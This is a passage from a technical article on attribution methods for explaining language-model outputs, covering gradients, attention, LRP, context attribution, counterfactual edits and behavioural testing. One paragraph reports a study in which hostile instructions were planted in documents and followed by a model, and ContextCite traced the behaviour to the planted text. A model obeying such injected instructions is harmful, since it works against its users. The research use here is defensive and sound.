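Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For f = x₁ × x₂ with a baseline of zero, the path passes through the points (α, 2α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is 2α, which averages 1 over the path, and multiplying by x₁ = 1 gives 1. The gradient with respect to x₂ is α, which averages ½, and multiplying by x₂ = 2 also gives 1. The scores now sum to 2, the value of the function. For any differentiable model, the scores add up to the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline.

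Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a number of steps. With a single step at the input itself, the formula reduces to gradient times input and again gives 2 and 2. With 20 steps it gives 1.05 and 1.05, so the total is 5 per cent too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Practitioners can check the approximation by adding up the scores, and should use more steps if the total isn't close to the right difference.

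No such check exists for the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) and show that a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives 0 to the first input and 1 to the second. Each result is correct for its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings for text. They argue that training tends to give less important words smaller embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance, but they concede that this baseline isn't valid text. Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because a practitioner with no known right answer has no criterion for tuning these settings.

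Integrated Gradients has also been claimed to be the only method that meets certain conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims, and offer four new sets of conditions that single out the method within a certain class. Such conditions don't settle which method a practitioner should prefer. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it limits the result, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated Gradients and favour it, call the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

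The method can still suggest useful things to test. When applied to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, it showed that the model associated "how many" with a number, as expected, but also "charles" with a yes-or-no question. A practitioner could replace "charles" with another name and check whether the predicted type changes.

### Attention weights and the dispute about them

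Attention provides scores almost for free, because the model calculates them anyway. At each position in the text, a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) compares a query vector with a key vector for every token it can see. It converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, then mixes the tokens' value vectors in those proportions. A model does this many times over, in several parallel "heads" in each of its layers. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which studies models that read images, gives the simplest way to get one score per token, the average over all L layers and H heads:

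Attnᵢ = (1 / LH) × Σ A(t, i),

where A(t, i) is the weight that position *t* gives to token *i* in one head of one layer. This takes one forward pass and software that exposes the weights.

The argument for treating attention weights as explanations is that they are part of the model's computation. These models pass information between tokens only through attention, so the weights show where information could have come from. Danilevsky and colleagues found attention in wide use and noted that it appeals to human intuition about where a model is "focusing". In 2020 they considered it unsettled how much attention explains.

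Critics object that attention weights cover only part of the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point about older recurrent networks, in which a word could also influence the output through the network's memory. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues make the same point about transformers in *AttnLRP* (2024), citing evidence that the feed-forward layers between the attention steps store much of a model's factual knowledge. They add that the weights aren't specific to an output, so the same map would have to explain both why the model labels a review positive and why it doesn't label it negative. Attention weights also can't be negative, so a map of them can't show that "bad" counted against the label the model chose.

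Some variants partly address the problems with raw attention. Attention rollout combines the maps of successive layers, because each position in a later layer already contains information from many words. Other variants multiply the weights by gradients to tie them to a particular output, although one well-known version credits only evidence in favour of that output. The gradients add information from outside the attention weights, which in effect supports the critics of using the weights alone. A token can have a large weight and contribute little if its value vector is close to zero. For diagnosis, raw attention is reasonable evidence of where a model could have drawn information from, but poor evidence of what changed its answer.

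### Layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. For an ordinary linear layer the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ,

where xᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*, zⱼ is the total that *j* received, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit received 3 from one input and −1 from another, for a total of 2, and has a relevance of 1 to hand back. The first input gets 3/2 × 1 = 1.5 and the second gets −1/2 × 1 = −0.5. The total stays at 1, and keeping it constant from layer to layer is the central principle of the method.

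Transformers are difficult for LRP because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the value vectors. An earlier version of LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the value vectors. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues developed, divides it equally between the two. For example, if f = x₁ × x₂ at (1, 2), where x₁ is an attention weight and x₂ a value, the earlier rule gives them 0 and 2, while AttnLRP gives them 1 each. Only AttnLRP can therefore trace an output to the words that determined where the model attended.

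The softmax function and normalisation layers also need their own rules. Softmax, which turns comparisons into attention weights, gives a positive output even when all its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues assign the part of the relevance that no input accounts for to a hidden constant, so the words' scores need not add up exactly to the output. Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network, would absorb almost all the relevance under the same treatment, so AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as fixed and passes the relevance straight through. These choices have mathematical justifications, but other LRP variants make different ones.

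Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still receive different LRP scores, because LRP's rules depend on the network's internal structure. Gradients don't have this problem. This difference in scores matters most when a team compares two versions of a model. If the scores change after retraining, the model may be relying on different words, or it may be doing the same thing with different weights.

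AttnLRP takes little more compute than computing a gradient. Arras and colleagues show that changing a few local rules in the backward pass and then multiplying by the input gives an equivalent but simpler and faster implementation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version of this for forecasting models and needs just one backward pass. LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, is still under active development, according to its documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes running LRP on the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients, with the aim of supporting any model. If the tool itself is maintained, that would help with the unmaintained libraries that practitioners complain about.

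### Settings and running costs

| Method | Access | Model runs for one score | Choices that change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Output score | n + 1 for n words | Whether to delete, mask or replace; size of the deleted unit |
| LIME | Output score | One per sample; 5,000 in the original timing test | Sample count, random seed, σ, number of words kept, mask |
| Kernel SHAP | Output score | 2ⁿ for exact values, otherwise one or more per sample | What replaces absent words, sample count, random seed |
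| Gradient times input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | Which score to explain |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Baseline, number of steps |
| Attention | Internal attention weights | One forward pass | Which layers and heads, and how to combine them |
| AttnLRP | Weights | One forward and one backward pass, or two forward and one backward to save memory | Propagation rules |

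The choice of score affects nearly every method in the table. The figures for "not bad" are probabilities, but many researchers explain the logit, the raw score behind the probability. If the calculation for "not bad" uses log-odds, the Shapley values become 1.32 for "not" and −0.47 for "bad". In magnitude, the value for "bad" rises from a fifth of the value for "not" to more than a third, although the model and the review are the same. With a generated summary, the practitioner must first decide what to score.

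Random seeds affect only the sampling methods, while the choice of baseline or mask can shift every explanation in the same direction. Such a shift is more dangerous than seed variation when someone is looking for a recurring failure, because it looks just like a consistent fault in the model. Averaging over more samples won't remove it, but repeating a few explanations with a different baseline or mask might expose it.

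Whether the amount of computation matters depends on the model. In 2016, LIME with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for an image network. Achtibat and colleagues tested Kernel SHAP only on image models because they found that it needed a prohibitive amount of computation on larger language models. Methods that remove words have an advantage in memory use, which doesn't grow with the length of the calculation, whereas backward passes must keep or recompute the intermediate results of every layer. Achtibat and colleagues report that recomputing slows the growth in memory, but they give that growth as logarithmic in the number of layers in their text and as a square root in their table.

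Suppose a classifier labels company reports by type of misconduct, and a practitioner wants to know which parts of a 1,200-token report it used. Deleting the tokens one by one takes 1,201 runs, including one on the full report. Integrated Gradients with 100 steps takes 100 gradient calculations, and AttnLRP takes two or three passes. These figures are for one report, and diagnosis usually involves many. For 200 reports, LIME with 5,000 samples each would need a million runs, which would be slow on a local model and expensive on a hosted model that charges per request.

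Without access to the weights, the practitioner can reduce the number of runs by scoring whole paragraphs. Deleting one paragraph at a time takes 13 runs per report, and even exact Shapley values for twelve paragraphs take only 2¹² = 4,096 runs. Paragraph scores would show whether the classifier used paragraph eleven, but the practitioner would need a second round of deletions inside that paragraph to find out whether the classifier responded to Lindt's name, her job or the false accounts.

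## Why is generated text harder to explain than a label?

An attribution method has one score to explain when a classifier assigns a label, but a generated text has a probability for every token. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library for explaining generated text. Its basic output is a table in which the entry Aᵢⱼ shows how much input token *i* contributed to output token *j*. For a classifier, the table would have a single column.

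Explaining a 100-token summary of an 800-token report requires 80,000 scores, one for each pair of report and summary tokens. Each summary token also needs a score for every summary token before it, from one for the second token to 99 for the hundredth, which adds 4,950 scores.

Filling the table takes less work than you might expect from its size. A model can score a finished text in one run, so deleting one input token and rerunning the model on the same summary gives new probabilities for all 100 output tokens. Deletion fills all 80,000 cells in 801 runs. Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each output token, so gradient times input takes 100 passes, and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 5,000 gradient calculations. Reading the table is harder, because nobody can search 80,000 numbers for one summary, let alone for the 200 summaries in which a failure recurs.

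### Grouping the scores

Grouping makes the table smaller. If the report has 40 sentences and the summary has five, scoring sentence against sentence leaves 200 numbers, and deleting one sentence at a time takes 41 runs. Deleting a whole sentence can also reveal the influence of words that duplicate each other, because it removes them all at once. But as with paragraph scores, the practitioner can't see which words inside a sentence mattered.

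A practitioner can also compute token scores first and add them up afterwards, which Inseq supports. This keeps the score for each token but doesn't save computation.

Grouping the output can hide more than grouping the input. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes functions added to Captum, an open-source explanation library. When the user supplies a target text, Captum explains its log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In one example, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the target gives his interests as golf, hiking and cooking. The table shows the paper's Shapley values for this example, and the last column gives their sums, calculated before rounding.

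| Part of the prompt | Golf | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

A score of 1.08 corresponds to multiplying a probability by nearly three, so the city had a large effect on "golf". It had almost as large an effect in the opposite direction on "hiking". Someone who looked only at the sum would conclude that the city hardly mattered.

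The example also shows why the choice of units matters. Replacing only "Palm" would produce a city that doesn't exist, and the model's response to a nonsensical name is weak evidence of how it responds to Palm Coast. Captum lets the user treat the whole name as one feature, swap it for another real city, or change the city and state together. The user still has to choose a baseline, but the problem is more manageable because they can read the replacement and judge whether it makes sense.

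The same functions can score examples in a prompt. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify a fifth, which was favourable. All four examples had negative scores for the answer "Positive", including the one that was a positive review. The scores sum to −0.56. If they are in log-probabilities, Captum's default for a target text, the examples together cut the probability of the right answer by about 43 per cent. A practitioner could test this by removing the examples, though a result from one review doesn't show that the examples hurt performance in general.

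Both libraries were available by December 2023, when Dhaini and colleagues began the interviews in which practitioners asked for better support for text generation. The interviewees may not have known about the libraries, or may have found them inadequate.

### What a fixed output leaves out

Most of these calculations hold the output fixed. The software removes part of the input, has the model score the original output again instead of generating a new one, and records the change in its probability.

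Suppose a summary contains the sentence "The board dismissed the chair", and its probability falls from 0.03 to 0.001 when the software deletes paragraph two of the source. Without that paragraph, the model might have written that the chair resigned, left the chair out, or written "The directors removed the chair", which means the same as the original sentence. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) points out that equivalent words such as "PC" and "computer" compete for probability. A large drop can therefore reflect a change of wording with no change of content.

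Each word a model generates can depend on the words it has already written as well as on the input. In one *Inseq* example, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch and turned "her" into *zijn*, meaning "his". The English word "teacher" scored only 0.03 for that pronoun, while *leraar*, the word for a male teacher that the model had just written, scored 0.13. This suggests that the model's earlier choice of noun contributed to the wrong pronoun. A practitioner who scored only the English sentence would miss this likely cause.

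### Explaining one word against another

A single output token can be hard to explain too, because choosing it involves several decisions at once. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input gives the highest score to "from". That is reasonable, since "from" needs a verb ending in "-ing" after it, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "walking" or "crying".

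Contrastive attribution asks why the model preferred the actual token, *a*, to a named alternative, *b*. Yin and Neubig adapt deletion and two gradient methods to this question. With log-probabilities, the deletion version is

Generated text is harder to explain than a label partly because a language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, while a classifier usually chooses from a few labels. An explanation of why the model produced token a is therefore often easier to interpret when it compares a with a specific alternative, b. For an input x, the effect of input token i on that choice can be measured as Sᵢ = [log P(a | x) − log P(a | x without i)] − [log P(b | x) − log P(b | x without i)]. A positive score means that including token i makes a more likely relative to b.

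The first bracket is the ordinary deletion score for the actual token, and the second is the same score for the alternative. Anything that helps both tokens equally cancels out. The word "dog" stands out when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" stands out when it is compared with "walking".

A practitioner might want to know why a model continues the prompt "The box of letters here" with "is" instead of "are".

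| Prompt | P("is") | P("are") | Score for "is" alone | Score for "is" against "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.50 | 0.25 | | |
| Without "here" | 0.25 | 0.125 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0 |
| Without "box" | 0.20 | 0.60 | ln 2.5 = 0.92 | ln 6 = 1.79 |

The word "here" makes a verb more likely but doesn't affect the choice between singular and plural, so its contrastive score is zero, even though its ordinary score is almost as high as that of "box". Removing "box" makes "is" less likely and "are" more likely, and its contrastive score includes both changes.

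Without the logarithm, "here" would get a contrastive score of 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, only because "is" started with a higher probability. Logits and log-probabilities give the same contrastive scores because they differ by a term that is the same for both tokens and cancels. Contrastive attribution therefore avoids the arbitrary choice between the two, which affects ordinary scores.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. For each pair, they used rules to identify the word that should determine the correct form. Overall, contrastive scores picked out that word better than ordinary scores, and the advantage tended to grow when the word was further from the prediction. Ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. But the model may not rely on the grammatically relevant word, so the test measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

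In one study, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with gradient times input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. With deletion, they were right 63.1 per cent of the time using the ordinary version and 64.6 per cent using the contrastive one. The improvement from ordinary to contrastive was statistically significant for both methods but was less than two percentage points. On the cases that GPT-2 got wrong, which matter most for diagnosis, accuracy with either contrastive method was 52.3 per cent, barely better than chance.

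Contrastive scores also depend on which alternative the practitioner chooses. The choice is easy when comparing "is" with "are", but harder for a summary, where the better text might differ from the actual one in every sentence.

### Tracing a statement to its source

For many failures, a practitioner only wants to know which part of a document led to one doubtful statement and doesn't need the whole table. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this context attribution in *ContextCite*. They distinguish sources that caused a model to write a statement from sources that support it, which is useful for diagnosis because the two can differ. If a model misreads a sentence about the chair and writes that Lindt was dismissed, the misread sentence caused the claim, but no passage supports it.

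ContextCite works much like LIME but removes sentences instead of words. Each sentence has an even chance of staying in a sample, and the linear formula predicts the logit of the original statement's probability. The fitting procedure pushes most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter for any one statement, so 32 runs were enough to explain a response based on a 98-sentence document. Deleting each sentence in turn would take 99 runs.

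Random removal also splits the credit between two sentences that state the same fact, whereas deleting one sentence at a time would give both zero. In ContextCite's samples, the fact is always available when the first sentence is present and half the time when that sentence is absent, so each sentence gets about half the credit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summarisation. With 32 runs, it matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and deletion at finding sentences whose removal made the response less likely. Attention came close on one model but did poorly on the other, so testing attention on only one model could have been misleading. In a separate test, a model assessed the accuracy of its own answers better when it was given only the highest-scoring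 sentences instead of the whole context.

The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it does need the probability the model assigns to a text that the practitioner supplies. A hosted service that reports probabilities only for newly generated tokens doesn't provide this.

PECoRe, Sarti and colleagues' method for translation, first finds the output tokens worth explaining. It scores the same translation with and without the preceding sentences and flags the tokens whose probabilities change most. For each flagged token, it finds what the model would have written without the context and uses contrastive gradients to trace the difference back to particular words. PECoRe therefore shows some of what the model could have written instead, though only one token at a time.

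On ordinary Wikipedia passages, the method found errors that a developer might not think to look for. One model translated a rugby score of "26-00" as "26:00", apparently because the previous sentence gave a kick-off time of 10:00. Another used the feminine pronoun *elles* for a king and a woman, relying on a phrase about a crowd of market women. A developer could easily test both explanations, for example by removing the kick-off time. However, the quality of the explanations varied widely across 650 translations in which people had marked the relevant words. Mistakes in choosing which tokens to explain also carried over into the second step.

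### Choosing the units and the replacements

Sentences are not always the right unit for an explanation. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes MExGen, a framework that starts with large units and moves to smaller ones. It works with different attribution algorithms, and the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. MExGen converts each output text into a number so that methods designed for a single score can be used on generated text. The paper reports that its explanations can be more faithful to the model's behaviour around a given input.

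Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *CafGa* that MExGen refines only the highest-scoring groups, so it can miss an important phrase in a paragraph that scores low overall. Their tool, CafGa, lets the user choose the units by selecting phrases on the screen, then calculates a Kernel SHAP score for each one.

CafGa can also score newly generated answers. For each altered prompt, it requests ten replies, applies a rule such as "the answer contains 'no'", and uses the proportion that pass as the score. This works with text-only access and treats differently worded answers as equal if they pass the same rule. But ten replies give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points if the true proportion is one half. The method also requires many replies, 20,880 for 20 phrases with the usual maximum of 2,088 samples. The interactive version limits the number of samples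 to keep the waiting time reasonable.

Boyle and colleagues had ten people, six of them experienced in machine learning, create explanations with CafGa. Four other experts then compared these with automatic explanations for the same inputs, and preferred the human groupings in 64 per cent of comparisons, MExGen in 28 per cent and an automatic variant of SHAP in 8 per cent. The study measured which explanation the experts found most helpful, and with only four judges it is weak evidence even of that. When users choose the units, someone who already suspects a phrase will probably isolate it, and may then take a high score as confirmation. To counter this, CafGa shows a graph of how the answer changes as it removes the highest-scoring phrases.

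Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, remove the choice of replacement instead. For each prompt token, their method considers every token in the vocabulary that could stand in its place. The score for token *i* is

Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / Σ P(r | p with t in place of i) × P(t | rest of p) ],

where *r* is the response, *p* is the prompt and the sum runs over every token *t*. The last factor is the probability of finding *t* in that position given the words on both sides, which the method calculates with Bayes' rule. There is no mask and no baseline to set.

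This definition gives low scores to predictable words, even important ones. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.10 with the original word and 0.01 with its only plausible replacement. If the rest of the prompt makes the original word 90 per cent likely, the average in the denominator is 0.091 and the score is only 0.09. If the original word is 10 per cent likely, the average is 0.019 and the score is 1.66. The word has the same tenfold effect in both cases. A score near zero therefore suggests that the word added little to what the rest of the prompt implied, but the word may still affect the response.

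Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models, all with fewer than two billion weights, on seven prompts. In most cases, the method did better than five alternatives or came close to them on standard measures of faithfulness, but it needs far more computation. A 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require 2.5 million combinations, and the reported running times are in GPU hours. The team suggests considering only the most likely replacements to reduce the computation.

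One case from Shilpika and colleagues shows how such a score can lead to a repair. A small Llama model gave a confused answer to a prompt that labelled its text "Passage". Part of that label had a negative score, meaning the model would have been more likely to give that answer with a different token there. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. Shilpika and colleagues infer that the "Passage" format was rare in the model's training data, but they could not check this because they had no access to the data.

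### What attribution can express about each failure

Attribution handles invented facts better than other failures, because the doubtful words appear in the output and can be examined. If context attribution points to a sentence that doesn't support the claim, the model probably misread or misapplied that sentence, and the practitioner can check by rewriting it. If no sentence scores highly, the claim may come from what the model learned in training, which is how Cohen-Wang and colleagues interpret such a result. It could also come from the wording of the question or from an earlier error in the same response. If the first sentence of a summary invents a name, the second may repeat it, and a method that scores only the document will find no source for the repetition. Attribution to the input also can't identify the training text behind a false claim.

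An omission leaves no output token to attribute. The practitioner has to write the missing text and ask why the model didn't produce it. Inseq allows this, since it can score any text that the user supplies. For the Lindt summary, the practitioner could take the third sentence that the model wrote and compare it with "Maria Lindt, the auditor, signed the false accounts". Suppose the log-probabilities are −20 for the actual sentence and −32 for the one about Lindt. Deleting the opening paragraph changes them to −26 and −31, and deleting paragraph eleven changes them to −20 and −50. The contrastive scores in favour of the actual sentence are then

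- opening paragraph: (−20 + 26) − (−32 + 31) = 7
- paragraph eleven: (−20 + 20) − (−32 + 50) = −18.

The opening paragraph favoured the sentence that left Lindt out, and paragraph eleven favoured the one that included her. The second score also shows that the application didn't trim paragraph eleven, but not that the model came close to mentioning her. Her name appears nowhere else in the report, so paragraph eleven is bound to matter once the software forces the model to write about her. Much of the −18 may come from the tokens of her name. The practitioner could reduce this effect by using a sentence that begins "An auditor", or by comparing only the first token where the two versions differ.

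The result also depends on the wording and position of the missing sentence. *Inseq* warns that forced text can mislead when it is very different from what the model would write on its own. Trying several versions of the sentence would show how much the scores depend on these choices.

Explaining why a model ignored an instruction also requires an alternative output for comparison, but that alternative may be a single token. Suppose the prompt asks for at most three sentences and the model writes five. After the third sentence, the model begins a fourth instead of producing the special token that ends the text. The practitioner can compare the first token of the fourth sentence with the end token, and score the whole instruction as one unit. If the score is close to zero, the instruction had little effect on that choice. If the score clearly favours stopping, something else in the prompt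 or the summary outweighed the instruction. Instructions such as "do not speculate" are harder to study, because they apply to the whole text and the practitioner must write a version that obeys them.

Sometimes the model fails to follow one instruction because it follows another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hostile instructions in documents. When the model followed them, the researchers' method, ContextCite, ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. The same approach might reveal an accidental conflict, such as an old template that still contains an instruction to answer in detail, though this may be less clear-cut than an attack.

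When a model repeats itself, the most likely source is the text it has already written, so the attribution must include earlier output tokens among the inputs. Inseq offers this as an option, but ContextCite doesn't. If a repeated sentence depends mainly on its first occurrence, the model is probably copying itself. Attribution can't show whether the way the software picks tokens keeps the repetition going, because the software picks each token after the model has calculated the probabilities. Changing the sampling settings tests this directly.

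Wrong reasoning is the hardest of these failures to express as scores. In an example from Boyle and colleagues, a customer doesn't eat raw meat, and a model declines to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences highlighted the two relevant ones, and separating the key phrases raised the explanation's measured fidelity from 0.77 to 0.96. In their account, the user concludes that the model reasoned correctly, but the scores support only the weaker conclusion that its answer depended on the right phrases. The model could have reacted to "raw" and "don't want" without connecting either to the menu.

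The same limit applies when the answer is wrong. If a model adds two figures when it should have subtracted one from the other, both will probably get high scores, as they would if it had subtracted correctly. Scores for pairs of phrases could show that the figures mattered jointly, but not which operation the model used. A practitioner could test that by increasing the figure that should have been subtracted and checking whether the answer rises or falls.

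## What do edited inputs, training examples and uncertainty scores add?

A practitioner can test a model by editing its input, for example by raising one figure and checking whether the answer goes up or down. This shows how the model responds to a particular change, but it doesn't give each word a score. If a small edit changes the output, the edited input is a counterfactual. Suppose the summariser leaves Lindt out, but names her when "auditor" is changed to "chief executive". An attribution score for "auditor" could show that the word mattered, but not which replacement would have produced a different summary.

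### Writing and checking counterfactuals

People can write counterfactuals by hand, but this is slow and they tend to try the obvious edits. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) automates the work by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user supplies a sentence and can add a code for the type of edit, such as "negation" or "delete", and mark where the change should go. The software discards edits to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original, since these are often nonsense.

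Wu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether two questions are duplicates. It was 98.2 per cent confident that two questions about helping a friend with depression were the same. SHAP gave "friend" a low weight, yet changing it to "woman" in one question reversed the prediction. Replacing "in depression" with "suicidal" did not change the prediction, even though SHAP gave "in depression" a high weight. Wu and colleagues point out that SHAP and LIME packages mask words, so the scores may not match the model's behaviour on natural text.

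To test whether people learn anything new from such edits, the researchers recruited 13 graduate students with experience in model explanation. The students saw SHAP scores and tried about six edits of their own per example, then predicted the model's response to further edits. They were wrong 45 per cent of the time, close to chance, on edits that the software had chosen because they contradicted the SHAP scores. This shows that people can miss such surprises even after experimenting, perhaps because 84 per cent of the students' own edits changed the words with the highest scores. The study doesn't show how common the surprises are.

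Polyjuice has two weaknesses as an explanation method. It was trained on pairs of original and edited sentences, and *TIGTEC* (2023) notes that many classification tasks have no such pairs. It also generates edits without using the model under study, which serves only to filter them afterwards. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) therefore questions how well the edits reflect that model.

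Newer generators use a large language model to edit the text, then test the edit. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model rewrites the text to obtain a chosen label, and the classifier then labels the result. If the result does not get the chosen label, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of words with high attribution scores, or a written critique. The process stops at the first success, because further rewriting can undo it.

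Researchers usually check whether the prediction changed, how close the edited text is to the original, and how fluent the edited text is. The table gives the first two for a 70-billion-weight Llama model editing inputs to a BERT classifier. The maximum similarity is 1. FIZLE, an earlier method, makes a single request with no feedback.

| Method | Film reviews: prediction changed | Film reviews: similarity | News topics: prediction changed | News topics: similarity |
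|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4% | 0.87 | 41.6% | 0.71 |
| iFlip, written critique | 99.6% | 0.90 | 90.0% | 0.53 |
| iFlip, all feedback combined | 100% | 0.90 | 97.5% | 0.46 |

Feedback helped a lot on news topics, but the successful edits were also much larger. Turning an article about football into one about banking will change the predicted topic, but a practitioner learns almost nothing from that. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the critique version changed the prediction only 57 to 68 per cent of the time. iFlip did better than two earlier methods in a user study, but the study had only three participants and ten examples.

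The explained model can also write its own counterfactuals. *Macro* (2026) does this in several languages, then runs the same model on the edited text and counts the edit only if the prediction changes. This check is essential because a model can be wrong about whether an edit would change its answer.

A summariser has no label to change, but the practitioner can, as CafGa does, apply a rule such as "the summary names Lindt" to several summaries of each version of the input. Even a reliable counterfactual can be ambiguous. Changing "auditor" to "chief executive" changes both Lindt's rank and her relation to the company, and either could explain why she now appears in the summary. Trying "junior auditor" and "finance director" would help separate the two.

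### Behavioural test suites

A counterfactual concerns a single report, but practitioners may also need to test a behaviour across many inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList for this purpose, adapting an idea from software engineering. Users list the capabilities a task needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, then write tests of up to three types for each. Templates with slots for words such as names and verbs generate hundreds of cases from one idea.

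| Test type | What it requires | Example for the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The model gets simple cases right. | Write 100 short reports that each name one person responsible for a fraud. Every summary should name that person. |
| Invariance | An irrelevant change leaves the output the same. | Replace "Maria Lindt" with "Erin Walsh" throughout. Summaries should name Walsh as often as they named Lindt. |
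| Directional expectation | A relevant change moves the output in a known direction. | Add to paragraph eleven that a court sent Lindt to prison. Summaries should not name her less often. |

Invariance and directional tests need only an expected relationship between two outputs, not a correct answer for each input. They therefore suit summaries, which rarely have a single correct version. But two summaries of the same report may differ in wording by chance, so the tester must decide what has to stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues had a similar problem with classifiers and counted an invariance failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

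The tests exposed faults that accuracy figures had not shown. A BERT sentiment classifier was right on 91.5 per cent of the sentences with negation in a standard dataset, but it failed on 84.8 per cent of simple sentences that ended by negating a negative opinion, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on at least 90 per cent of the same cases in late 2019. Current systems may do far better, but any model can score well on a dataset and still do poorly on a specific skill.

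Ribeiro and colleagues also tried CheckList with practitioners. The Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service spent about five hours on it, wrote roughly 30 tests and found many bugs they hadn't known about, although they already tested the service extensively. In a separate two-hour study, 18 people, eight of them from industry, tested a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average, while those with CheckList's capability list and templates wrote 13.5. CheckList users found almost three times as many bugs as the unaided group. The participants' task was to write tests, so these results don't show whether CheckList helps people explain or repair failures.

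### Testing a hypothesis on groups of errors

Teams usually diagnose a model's failures by having someone read a sample and write down likely causes. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ten papers that had done this. Their samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors and often covered less than 5 per cent of the total. The categories were also vague. When experts were asked to reproduce one published error category from its description, their groups ranged from 13.8 to 45.2 per cent of all errors.

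Errudite, their software, replaces such descriptions with precise queries. Its users write "more than 20 tokens" instead of "long", and the query retrieves every matching case, including those the model got right. The main example is BiDAF, a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. Several experts believed that BiDAF identified the type of answer a question needed but easily confused the right answer with others of the same type. For instance, when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it picked a composer from 1996.

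A query found 192 errors that fitted this description, or 5.7 per cent of the total. This seems to support the hypothesis, but BiDAF's accuracy was barely lower when a possible distractor was present. It was right 80 per cent of the time when the answer was a named entity, such as a person or a date, and 79 per cent when the passage also contained a possible distractor. Wu and colleagues also cite an accuracy of 88 per cent among cases in which the model chose the right type of entity. That figure is less informative because every correct answer has the right type, so selecting these cases removes only errors.

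Errudite can also rewrite every case in a group. The researchers used it to replace the wrong answer with "#" in the 192 errors. BiDAF then chose the correct answer in 48 per cent of cases and another wrong one in 29 per cent. In the remaining 23 per cent it chose the "#" itself, so the distractor can't have been the whole reason for those errors. The 48 per cent is harder to interpret, because removing the wrong answer leaves the model one fewer to choose from, and some corrections may show only that the right answer was its second choice.

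The same comparison would help with the summariser, which omitted 65 per cent of the important people who appeared only in the final third of a report. A practitioner who believes that late position causes the omissions would also need to measure the omission rate for important people who appear early. A rate of 10 per cent would support the hypothesis, but a rate of 60 per cent would mean that position explains very little and make the three-sentence limit a more likely cause.

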